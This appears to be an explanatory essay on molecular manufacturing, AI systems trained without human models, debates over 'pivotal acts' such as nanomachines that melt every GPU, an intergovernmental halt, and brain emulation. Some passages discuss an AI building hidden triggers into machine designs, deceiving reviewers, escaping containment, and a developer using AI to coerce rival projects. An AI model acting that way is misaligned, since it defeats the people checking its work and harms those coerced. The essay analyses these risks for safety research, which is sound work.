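Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in an exchange with Drexler from 2001 to 2003 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He pictured a machine that holds atoms with fingers. It would need many fingers, because a reaction involves many atoms at once, and the fingers would not fit into the space around the reaction. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His tools would each carry one reactive molecule, and the neighbouring atoms would respond without anything gripping them, as they do in an enzyme. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and that biology can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his machines would use neither enzymes nor water.

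Drexler has the stronger argument about fingers, because recent experiments have moved carbon atoms to chosen sites and released them there without using fingers. But Smalley's broader doubt, that chemistry is generally too complicated to control this way, is harder to settle with a few successful reactions.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface at the scale of atoms. It roughly extrapolated that industry would get there in about 40 years if the smallest feature on a chip kept halving every five years. Manufacturing large objects this way would be much harder, since the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee noted that Drexler and others had given technical arguments for all three. But in a passage quoted in Foresight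 Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it concluded that the reliability of such systems is very difficult to predict and that experiments to support predictions did not seem to exist. It recommended such experiments. Drexler calls the recommendations favourable, and the committee did think the idea deserved experiments, but it did not find that the machines would work.

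Later sceptics have mostly accepted that the machines break no law of physics, but have asked whether anyone can get them to work. The physicist Richard Jones argued in the 2000s that small clusters of atoms and freshly cut surfaces tend to rearrange themselves, so a part might not keep its designed shape. He also worried about friction, and about how a machine that needs a perfectly clean vacuum would take in raw materials. Advocates concede much of this. Their list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, begins with the acknowledgement that a great many technical challenges must be overcome even to demonstrate feasibility.

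Drexler still defends the physics, and in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013) he argues from computer models of stiff structures that factory-style systems could work at high speed. His more recent essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* is about how to develop such systems. In 1981 he proposed starting with designed proteins, and he thinks AI has now removed the obstacle that held this up for 40 years. He still describes a long path ahead, with several generations of materials and devices after the first protein systems.

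A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a report from the launch of Drexler's design program, was unimpressed by better designs and asked why protein engineering had not taken over industries outside biology. Companies that make hydrogen from water use the rare metal iridium as a catalyst, although living things have enzymes for making hydrogen and people once had high hopes of engineering them. If poor design tools were the only problem, AI should now fix it and engineered enzymes should spread quickly. Better design will help much less if proteins are also too fragile or too expensive to use at scale. Whether engineered enzymes spread is a useful test of Drexler's view, because the evidence should arrive long before any molecular factory.

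### Placing atoms with a scanning probe

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published the most advanced work on direct placement, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. It uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip across a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. The tip is usually a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how its last few atoms are arranged.

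Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, turned the arrangement around. Their probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules stand upright on the sample opposite it. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that produces an image of the flat probe. It can also react with the probe, which becomes the workpiece. To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers:

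1. find an upright molecule from the image it produces;
2. raise the voltage to knock off the iodine atom that caps it, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms;
3. line the molecule up with the chosen site and set the voltage to zero;
4. bring the two surfaces together and apart again, 0.05 nm closer each time, taking an image after every attempt until something changes;
5. move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

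Moving the surfaces together drives the reaction. In the first experiment, in which the molecule removed a hydrogen atom, the calculated energy barrier was about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) when the surfaces were further apart. The barrier shrank and then disappeared as they approached, so the reaction could go ahead without heat.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to build with carbon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-covered silicon to make a reactive site. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, which is reactive everywhere.

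| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the neighbouring pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
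| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

These success rates are impressive for single reactions, but errors accumulate over a sequence. An eight-atom carbon pattern takes four steps, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance that all four work. The largest carbon pattern was an X of 18 atoms in nine pairs. On bare silicon, unpredictable results limited the researchers to about five controlled steps. With the redesigned tool, they removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

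Drexler's arm has 4 million atoms. Building it from carbon pairs would take 2 million placements, and even a 50% chance of a flawless arm would require an error rate below one in about 3 million. The 163 successes without a failure in the last row show only that the failure rate is probably below about 2%. Error correction would relax the requirement considerably, because a machine that could detect and undo most of its mistakes would need a very low rate only for the ones it missed. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward this when they removed stray silicon atoms that an earlier operation had left on the surface.

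The experiments used one large microscope and handled one molecule at a time, and all building with carbon was done at 4 K. The results come from the company that developed the method, so replication elsewhere would make them much more convincing. Still, they are the kind of reliability measurement that the National Research Council could not find in 2006.

### Self-assembly with DNA and proteins

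Molecules can also assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short DNA strands fold one long strand of some 7,000 bases into a planned shape about 100 nm across. The strands reach their places through random motion in water, and a single drop yields billions of copies, whereas a scanning probe makes one structure at a time.

In 2016, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported designing protein cages, each made of 120 units that assembled themselves into a shell 24 to 40 nm across. The group's AI system RFdiffusion, published in 2023, generates new protein shapes. When the group used it to design proteins that attach to particular targets, about 19% of the designs tested in the laboratory worked, a much higher rate than earlier methods achieved.

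The National Research Council explained that the main weakness of simple self-assembly is that it cannot correct errors. If each part joins correctly 99.9% of the time, a structure of 100 parts comes out right about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 parts 37%, and one of 10,000 parts less than 0.01%. Biology and industry reduce this problem by assembling in stages and removing defective pieces before the next stage begins. The ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells, can assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, but other ribosomes must first make those proteins.

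The larger gap is between a structure and a machine that makes other structures. A protein cage only has to hold together, whereas an assembler has to move through a sequence of positions, pick up the right molecule at each one and cause a reaction. Ribosomes do this, but only to make chains of amino acids. Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into the field, does not count DNA origami or scanning tunnelling microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither allows programmable manufacturing of large objects.

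Scanning probes can make strong bonds at chosen sites, but they are slow and need extreme cold. Self-assembly is fast and works in warm water, but its products are soft. Drexler's plan is to start with soft protein machines and use them to build stiffer ones. Nobody has demonstrated the first step, in which a designed protein machine builds and uses a part stiffer than itself.

### What the AI would learn from

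Shah used AlphaFold as the example of science without human models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been a famous problem for 50 years when, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned from the sequences of related proteins across many species and from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had been filling since 1971. The archive reflects which proteins people found interesting, but a system could learn little from it about how people think.

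That archive took people decades of experiments to build, and mechanosynthesis has nothing comparable. The success rates in the table above come from a total of 739 attempts. An AI could also read the rest of the chemistry literature, but most of it describes molecules moving freely in liquids and gases, not molecules held in position by a machine.

Simulation can fill part of the gap. The laws that govern electrons and atoms are known, so a computer can estimate what a tool will do before anyone makes it and can produce training data without human input. Drexler's free design program MSEP lets users model machinery such as a gear a few nanometres wide. According to Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025), such machinery exists only in simulations because current chemistry can't make it.

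The CBN experiments are a good test of how far simulation can be trusted. When the original tool pulls away from silicon, either the carbon-germanium bond inside the tool or the new carbon-silicon bond may break. Blue and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.213 and 5.184 eV, respectively. The difference of 0.03 eV is smaller than the error chemists usually aim for in such calculations, so the calculations couldn't reliably predict which bond would break. A silicon atom might instead come off the surface. In practice, the tool left its carbon behind in about half of the attempts on bare silicon and in 93% on the prepared hydrogen-covered surface.

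The chemists redesigned the tool by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond inside the tool to 5.488 eV. They also shortened the molecule's legs so that it would attach to the surface in fewer ways. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull silicon off the surface, and it did so every time. Simulation thus worked well when the margin was about 0.3 eV and poorly when it was about 0.03 eV. An AI that designed only reactions with large margins could rely much more on calculation, though it would have fewer reactions to choose from.

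Some questions will probably need new experiments, whatever the AI calculates. Quantum calculations accurate enough to model a reaction can handle a few hundred atoms, but not an arm of 4 million atoms. Methods that need less computation can handle more atoms, but researchers have to test them against measurements. They also need experiments to find reactions that nobody thought to simulate. In the bare-silicon experiments, for example, the surface sometimes rearranged itself after the tool removed two atoms, much as Jones had warned. Wear and contamination take time to appear, so a simulation of a brief motion may miss them.

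Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes. The redesigned tool gives his view some support, since two changes to a molecule transformed the result. But chemists had to synthesise the new molecule, and other staff had to prepare the probes, cool the microscope and interpret the images. An AI without human models could request each experiment by specifying a molecule, a site and a depth of approach, none of which involves describing people. Humans would still have to decide whether to build the laboratory, pay for it and carry out the requests. If the AI needed 100,000 test reactions and one microscope could run 20 a day, the tests would take almost 14 years, or about 50 days with 100 microscopes. Robots could do more of the routine work, but a system that ran its own laboratory would be much harder to contain than one that only solved design problems.

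### Checking a physical design

Molecular machines have no equivalent of a proof checker. Engineers can measure how often an arm puts carbon where they intended, but they can't rule out every other effect it might have by measurement.

Reliability is hard to test. If a machine passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Confirming Drexler's figure of one error in 10¹⁵ operations would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations without an error. One arm performing a million operations per second would need about 95 years. A thousand identical arms could do it in about five weeks, so testing becomes easier once a factory exists. It is hardest for the first machines, which people know least about.

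More tests of the same sort would not reveal a function that appears only under unusual conditions. A part might catalyse an unwanted reaction when exposed to some chemical outside the laboratory, or shed reactive fragments after a year. An AI with goals of its own might even build in a hidden trigger. Researchers have already made DNA boxes that open in the presence of a particular DNA strand. If that strand is 30 bases long, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years.

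Inspecting the structure would avoid some of this guesswork, because engineers could compare every atom with the design. They can't yet do so reliably even for tiny structures. Blue and colleagues note that they can't tell from their images alone exactly how the carbon atoms are bonded. Cowie and colleagues identified their products by combining images with simulations and known chemistry, but 11 of their 351 attempts produced isolated features that they couldn't explain. Scanning can also change the structure, as in one case where silicon atoms moved to new positions, perhaps because of the microscope's electric field. In a machine with millions of atoms, most would be hidden inside. Even if every atom matched the design, engineers would still need to find out what else the design can do.

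Engineers can reduce the problem by restricting which designs they accept. They could require the AI to use a small library of simple parts that people have tested individually, and reject any design with atoms whose purpose they don't understand. Independent software could simulate the machine, and a proof could show that it stays within certain limits, though the proof would be only as reliable as the agreed physical model. The builders could also make the machine depend on a fuel that exists only in the laboratory. All of these restrictions would reduce performance, and people would have to keep them even when the AI offered a better design that was too complicated to understand.

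Leaving out human models makes deliberate deception harder, because the AI would be worse at guessing which tests its reviewers are likely to skip, but it doesn't help prevent accidents. Someone still has to find out whether a new material is poisonous. Developers could let the AI learn toxicology, since it doesn't require predicting what people think, but the effects of chemicals on the brain are uncomfortably close to how people think, which they want to exclude. If they leave those effects out, people have to do the toxicity tests without the AI's help, before the machines leave the laboratory.

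## Using molecular machines to stop dangerous AI projects

If engineers can build the machines that Drexler describes, one possible use is to stop other groups from developing dangerous AI. In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky, an AI designs tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air, spread across the world and melt every GPU (graphics processing unit). Developers train and run most large AI systems on these chips.

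Yudkowsky explained the example in September 2021 to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, in a discussion that began with which AI systems anyone would need to align. Yudkowsky assumed that someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in every field, and that developers could then scale it up to dangerous levels. Even if politics went well, he expected only a very few groups to have it for the first three months to two years. After that, too many groups would have code that would destroy the world if somebody turned up its intelligence. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this. He thought this would require superintelligence, because otherwise people could already do it, and he knew of no way they could.

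He chose melting GPUs as an example, not a plan, because it has about the right power and is about as far outside acceptable politics as any real candidate would be. If someone was shocked, he could say that he didn't intend to do it. He expected the task to take an enormous amount of alignment work because the machines would have to work in the complicated open world. He had an easier act in mind but did not name it. Still, he considered engineering nanosystems less dangerous than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail, which makes the example a natural one for an AI without human models.

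### What the AI would have to know

Melting chips sounds like a physics problem, but the instruction has six parts, and they need different kinds of knowledge.

| Part of the task | What the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Find the chips | Knowledge of human artefacts, and predictions of behaviour once owners start hiding them |
| Disable them | Physics |
| Spare everything else | Knowledge of artefacts and of what people depend on |
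| Prevent new production | Knowledge of factories, and predictions of how manufacturers will adapt |
| Withstand people who object | Predictions of behaviour |
| Stop when told | A way to recognise an authorised signal |

Engineers could give the AI a description of every GPU on the market, and machines that reach every object would find the GPUs without information about where people keep them. The descriptions would teach the AI a lot about artefacts and little about how people think, but this approach works only until owners react. When someone in an online discussion suggested long-lived machines that destroy GPUs and do little else, a sceptic replied that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Other kinds of chips can do the same arithmetic, though less efficiently. The AI would have to predict the substitutes, or people would have to keep sending new descriptions.

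Sparing everything else is also difficult. Suppose the machines come across 100 billion chips that are not GPUs and misidentify one in a million. They would destroy 100,000 chips by mistake, some of which could be in ventilators or railway signals. Better physics might lower the error rate, but it would not settle whether to destroy a GPU that a hospital uses to process scans, because that depends on how doctors and patients would manage without it. The people in charge could write a list of exceptions, but an AI developer could then disguise its own chips as exceptions.

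The lack of human models matters most when people object. Governments, armies and owners would all want their computers back. One reader of the GPU example expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as the chips melted, seize its AI and put it to other uses. Molecular machines that are hard to remove would make it harder for data centre owners to recover their computers, but would not protect the team from police. The team could try to win governments over beforehand or outmanoeuvre them. Both depend on predicting people, which an AI without human models would leave to its operators.

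Stopping the machines is easier to specify. People would presumably want GPUs back once someone knew how to build safe AI, so the machines need an off switch. They could obey a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the AI could design this without understanding people. But if the machines ignored all objectors and obeyed whoever held the key, many people would try to steal it and its rightful owners could abuse it, which are problems that chemistry can't solve.

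A project could divide the work, with the AI designing machines from physics and a catalogue of chips while people handle the rest. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether abilities separate that cleanly. Ngo argued that evolution hardly selected human brains for science, so an AI with Einstein's scientific ability should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how much they can improve one without getting the other. He compared hoping to separate them to hoping to build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. Designing molecules and manipulating people surely have less in common than driving red cars and driving blue ones. AlphaFold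 supports Ngo's view to that extent, but predicting a protein's shape is a much narrower job than planning machines that work everywhere on Earth.

### New chips and better algorithms

Melting every existing GPU would not be decisive, because factories would make more. If factories doubled their output of computing power each year, the next year's output would equal everything they had made before, so the setback would last about a year. Arbital therefore counts GPU-melting nanomachines as a pivotal act only if they also prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. Development would then stop until somebody lifted the block.

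Destroying the chip factories as well would delay dangerous AI projects for longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), suggest that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs.

Even a permanent block on large systems would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, the same ability would take about 1/59,000 of the operations, and home computers might be enough. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold. To keep up,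 the machines would have to destroy smaller and smaller computers, or someone would have to stop people from doing the research. Stopping the research might be less destructive, but it would mostly require learning about people, to find out who is working on better algorithms.

### Whether technology alone gives control

The GPU example assumes that a group with powerful enough technology can impose its will on everyone else. Shah and several listeners argued about this in the question period after his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. Shah thought great knowledge of science alone might be enough to take over the world. He would bet against it, though 99% confidence seemed a bit too high to him.

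Ben Pace, who works on the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He said he could probably tell various stories in which someone invented nuclear weapons in 1800 and advanced technology helped that person strategically, not only as weaponry. Shah doubted it would help anyone but a major power in this way, and wanted to hear such a story.

Another participant, Donald Hobson, imagined a magic map that blows up any city he presses on. He couldn't really see how to take over the world with it, even if he accepted massive collateral damage. The map's owner could threaten every government on Earth, but would still need people to inspect laboratories, judge whether a government was complying and run whatever was left after an attack.

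The history of nuclear weapons gives Shah some support. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country that had them, and it was already a great power, but the Soviet Union still built its own. This is weak evidence, since the United States never used its monopoly to force the Soviet programme to stop. But its reluctance is part of the difficulty, because a group that controls a terrible weapon may be unwilling to use it.

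Pace agreed that the straightforward nuclear story sounds fairly unethical. He thought there were probably other ways, where someone provides so much value that they are more or less in charge of how the world goes. Joe Collman, also in the audience, asked whether that would solve AI safety or whether it was just "I'm in charge but there's still the problem". The owners of machines that melt GPUs would also be in charge without having solved AI safety, though they would have more time to work on alignment if they could stay in control.

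### Getting rich instead

Hubinger suggested a more peaceful route for STEM AI. Solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. It could also give the developer a decisive strategic advantage and allow heavy investment in aligning more general systems. This route suits an AI without human models much better than the GPU example because it doesn't require overpowering anyone, and the AI doesn't have to predict what customers want when their purchases show it.

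Money doesn't by itself slow competitors down. Suppose a company is one year ahead, and making its general AI safe would take three years longer than making an unsafe one. Its new wealth helps if it can shorten the three years to one or pay the competitors to wait. Otherwise, a competitor finishes first. In response to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah similarly argued that leaving out human models helps only if developers can hold off on building the most useful systems until they have solved the problems with human models. That requires either very strong global coordination or a single project that gets far ahead and quickly uses its AI for a decisive task.

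Scher and colleagues describe much smaller leads. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without making anyone else stop, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A breakthrough in molecular manufacturing might create a larger lead, but only if the company's other work kept pace.

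Hubinger also warned that the same technology could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Molecular manufacturing would obviously be useful for making better chips. If it made computing 100 times cheaper, everyone who could buy the chips would gain as much as from about four years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. The company could keep the chips for itself, or sell only medicines and materials. But it would then have to forgo sales of what is probably its most profitable product, while investors and its own government pressed it to sell.

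Scientific wealth could also pay for defence. A reader commenting on an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch asked why a safe leading project couldn't protect people with vaccines and deter attackers by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. An AI without human models might be very good at developing vaccines, but it might be less suited to deterrence, which works by changing what an opponent expects. The reader later conceded that less cautious projects might outpace the safe one. Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about defence because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

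### Critch's objections to planning such acts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that planning to shut down other AI projects by force does harm long before anyone can carry out the plan. He considers a developer that hopes to do this with AGI by hacking, destroying hardware with tiny robots, running media campaigns or making threats. Such a developer has to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions then become reluctant to work with it, and as it grows, its employees start to distrust one another. Once the developer has a powerful technology, its team feels pressure to use it before competitors can react.

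When employees leave and talk about the plan, competitors learn that someone is willing to break into their property. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the head of such a company would have to worry about employees taking the AI and using it against the company for their own idea of the greater good.

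Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction and that unsafe projects would probably appear if the world let everyone continue, but he denies that the first developer therefore has to stop the others itself. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who did not believe in them. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch also wants humanity to have tools for destroying computer hardware in an emergency, for example if a dangerous AI escapes onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

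His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many states and companies share the work of making the change. He imagines a much more secure internet, with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are scary, and that a vague proposal only sounds less scary. A security engineer in the discussion pointed out that a pulse emitter might in practice be a missile with a small explosion, in which case a system in the United States that mistakenly detected a rogue AI in China would fire a missile at China.

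Others thought Critch had misdiagnosed the disagreement. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* said that people who favour unilateral acts are not making a logical error, but are more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions. In this reader's view, there is no use calling something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to do it. A reply to the sequel distinguished an action that is unlikely to *cause* harm from one that is unlikely to *be followed by* harm. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a careful AI project that renounces drastic acts becomes less dangerous itself, but the world may not be safer if a careless project comes next. The writer wanted people to look for less destructive acts than melting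 GPUs and discuss them openly, without ruling any out beforehand.

Critch seems right that intending to stop other AI projects would harm a developer even if it never acted. His critics are right that spreading the act over many institutions does not remove the coercion, and an emitter network would need a great deal of it. Another reader of Critch's essay said that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. An AI without human models contributes only technical ability. A small group that relied on it would need an overwhelming technology, while a coalition of governments could manage with a modest one and might not need the AI at all.

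### An agreement between governments

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now argues for the political route. Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance there, propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress toward superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

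Under the agreement, people carry out most of the same tasks as the GPU machines. Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Owners may keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s (a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia), worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors check how the rest are used and track new chips as they leave the factories. The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To deal with better algorithms, it also restricts some AI research, and inspectors check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Countries that refuse to comply face diplomacy and sanctions first, and then possibly stronger measures to disrupt their projects. People can still use existing AI systems, as well as new ones for specific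 uses such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues believe that this agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. If they are right, it is the kind of act that Yudkowsky could not find in 2021, one that prevents disaster without superintelligence. But it lacks political support. They say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also concede that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though a smaller risk than they expect if development continues.

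The plan does not rely on any AI system for enforcement. It would probably also prevent anyone from building a very capable AI that does not model humans, because training on physics uses up the permitted operations just as training on conversations does. Smaller scientific systems could help with equipment, such as chips with tamper-resistant parts that show what the chips are being used for. The coalition would like these parts because inspectors otherwise need continuing physical access to the chips. An AI needs little knowledge of people to design such a part and prove that its logic is correct. The parts would reduce the number of inspections and let owners use their chips for more purposes, but the agreement could start without them.

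## Scanning and emulating human brains

Stopping other people's AI projects is one way to gain time for alignment research. Another is whole brain emulation, which could let some researchers think many times faster than a living brain.

In a scenario on Arbital, the operators of a behaviorist genie that can make molecular machines tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI must do this without simulating a whole human brain as a test. The operators then scan about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. This doesn't save the world by itself, because the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. Arbital counts it as a decisive task because the researchers would have almost unlimited time to check their work, instead of racing everyone else at equal speed.

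At that speed, each researcher gets 10,000 years of thinking per calendar year, or a century every 3.65 days. A one-day laboratory experiment would last 27 years for them, and a colleague outside the emulation who needed one minute to answer a question would keep them waiting for a week. They would mostly have to work on mathematics, theory and whatever programs they could run at their own speed.

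### The computing power for fifty researchers

Emulating 50 people at 10,000 times normal speed takes as much computation as emulating 500,000 at normal speed. The amount depends on how much detail a brain simulation needs. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power for several levels of detail in FLOPS (basic arithmetic operations per second). Most experts at their workshop expected the required level to be one of the three below.

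For comparison, an H100 chip can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second of the type that brain simulations use. The last column assumes that each data centre has the equivalent of a million H100s, a round figure for a very large data centre in 2026.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOPS for one brain | FLOPS for 500,000 | Data centres needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²³ | 7,500 |
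| Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 5 × 10²⁷ | 75 million |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 75 billion |

At the level of emulation that needs the least computing power, a single data centre could run about 67 people at normal speed. The fifty fast researchers would need almost 190 times the world's expected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. A memo from that year, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, puts that stock at the equivalent of 40 million H100s. The memo's figures are rough, because Anthropic's Claude helped write it and drafted most of the appendices containing the calculations.

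The memo's own estimate for emulating one brain is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS, which is low mostly because a program can skip idle connections. Memory then becomes the main constraint. One emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s just to store the state of its connections, and renting 20,000 H100s costs about $40,000 an hour.

Speed is a harder problem than cost. The chips have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which limits present hardware to about five times normal speed, according to the memo. At 10,000 times normal speed, each step would last 10 nanoseconds, enough time for light to travel 3 metres. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take a millisecond or more, so engineers could relax the timing somewhat, but the computer would still have to be very compact. The largest simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs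 at 1/120 of normal speed. Arbital's genie would therefore have to build a new kind of computer as well as a scanner, presumably with the same molecular machinery.

Running more copies can't fully make up for running them more slowly. At five times normal speed, 100,000 emulated researchers would do as many person-years of work as the fifty fast ones. But if a problem needed 50 years of thought in which each step depended on the last, the 100,000 would take ten calendar years, and the fast researchers would take less than two days.

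### From a preserved brain to a running one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Its example is an AI trained on someone's diary. The AI might imitate that person's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation would find the actual memory or report that there wasn't one.

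Copying the brain's causal processes suits an AI without human models. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but very little understanding of how these produce thought. A program that updates neurons correctly would reproduce someone's sense of humour even if its designer did not understand humour.

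The work has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Fit for an AI without human models |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Chemicals fix the tissue in place | Good |
| Image | Microscopes record every synapse (a connection between two neurons) | Good |
| Trace the wiring | Software follows each neuron through the images | Good for writing the software, but the finished map describes a person |
| Infer how cells behave | Experiments link a cell's shape and molecules to its responses | Good if the data come from separate cells |
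| Simulate | A computer updates every cell, along with a virtual body and surroundings | Good, except for choosing surroundings that a person can bear |
| Validate | Testers compare the emulation with the original | Poor |

Imaging requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and there are two main methods. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells very clearly, but it requires cutting a human brain into perhaps 30 to 40 million slices. It also can't distinguish most of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses and coloured labels can mark particular molecules. Both methods destroy the brain. According to the 2026 memo, even a superintelligence probably couldn't scan a living brain, because it would have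 to get several petabytes of information out through the tissue without damaging it.

Much of this work can be described without mentioning humans. In the question period after Garrabrant's 2021 conversation with Shah, Hobson suggested asking an AI to extract as much information as possible from an arbitrary lump of biochemicals, leaving out useless information such as random thermal motion. Garrabrant found this sort of approach plausible but did not know how to get from an AI that solves mathematical problems to reliable brain scanning. Tracing the brain's wiring is easier to specify. Sandberg and Bostrom propose generating artificial tissue with known wiring, slicing it virtually and measuring how much of the wiring the tracing software recovers. An AI could use that score to improve the software, and people could then run it on a scan of a real brain without giving the AI the scan.

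### Progress by 2026

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a published complete wiring diagram, or connectome. A 2024 diagram of a female's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus drew wide attention with a complete map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

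Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest detailed map of mouse tissue, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a human sample of similar size has about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

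Checking the traces has been the largest cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the traces by hand another $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Newer AI methods make far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think they reduce the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging for cubic-millimetre samples. If the same were true of a whole mouse brain, the total would be roughly $400–600 million. For a human brain, the memo suggests about $100 billion with current electron microscopes, or $4 billion with an expansion microscopy system that combines the best existing parts but that nobody has yet assembled.

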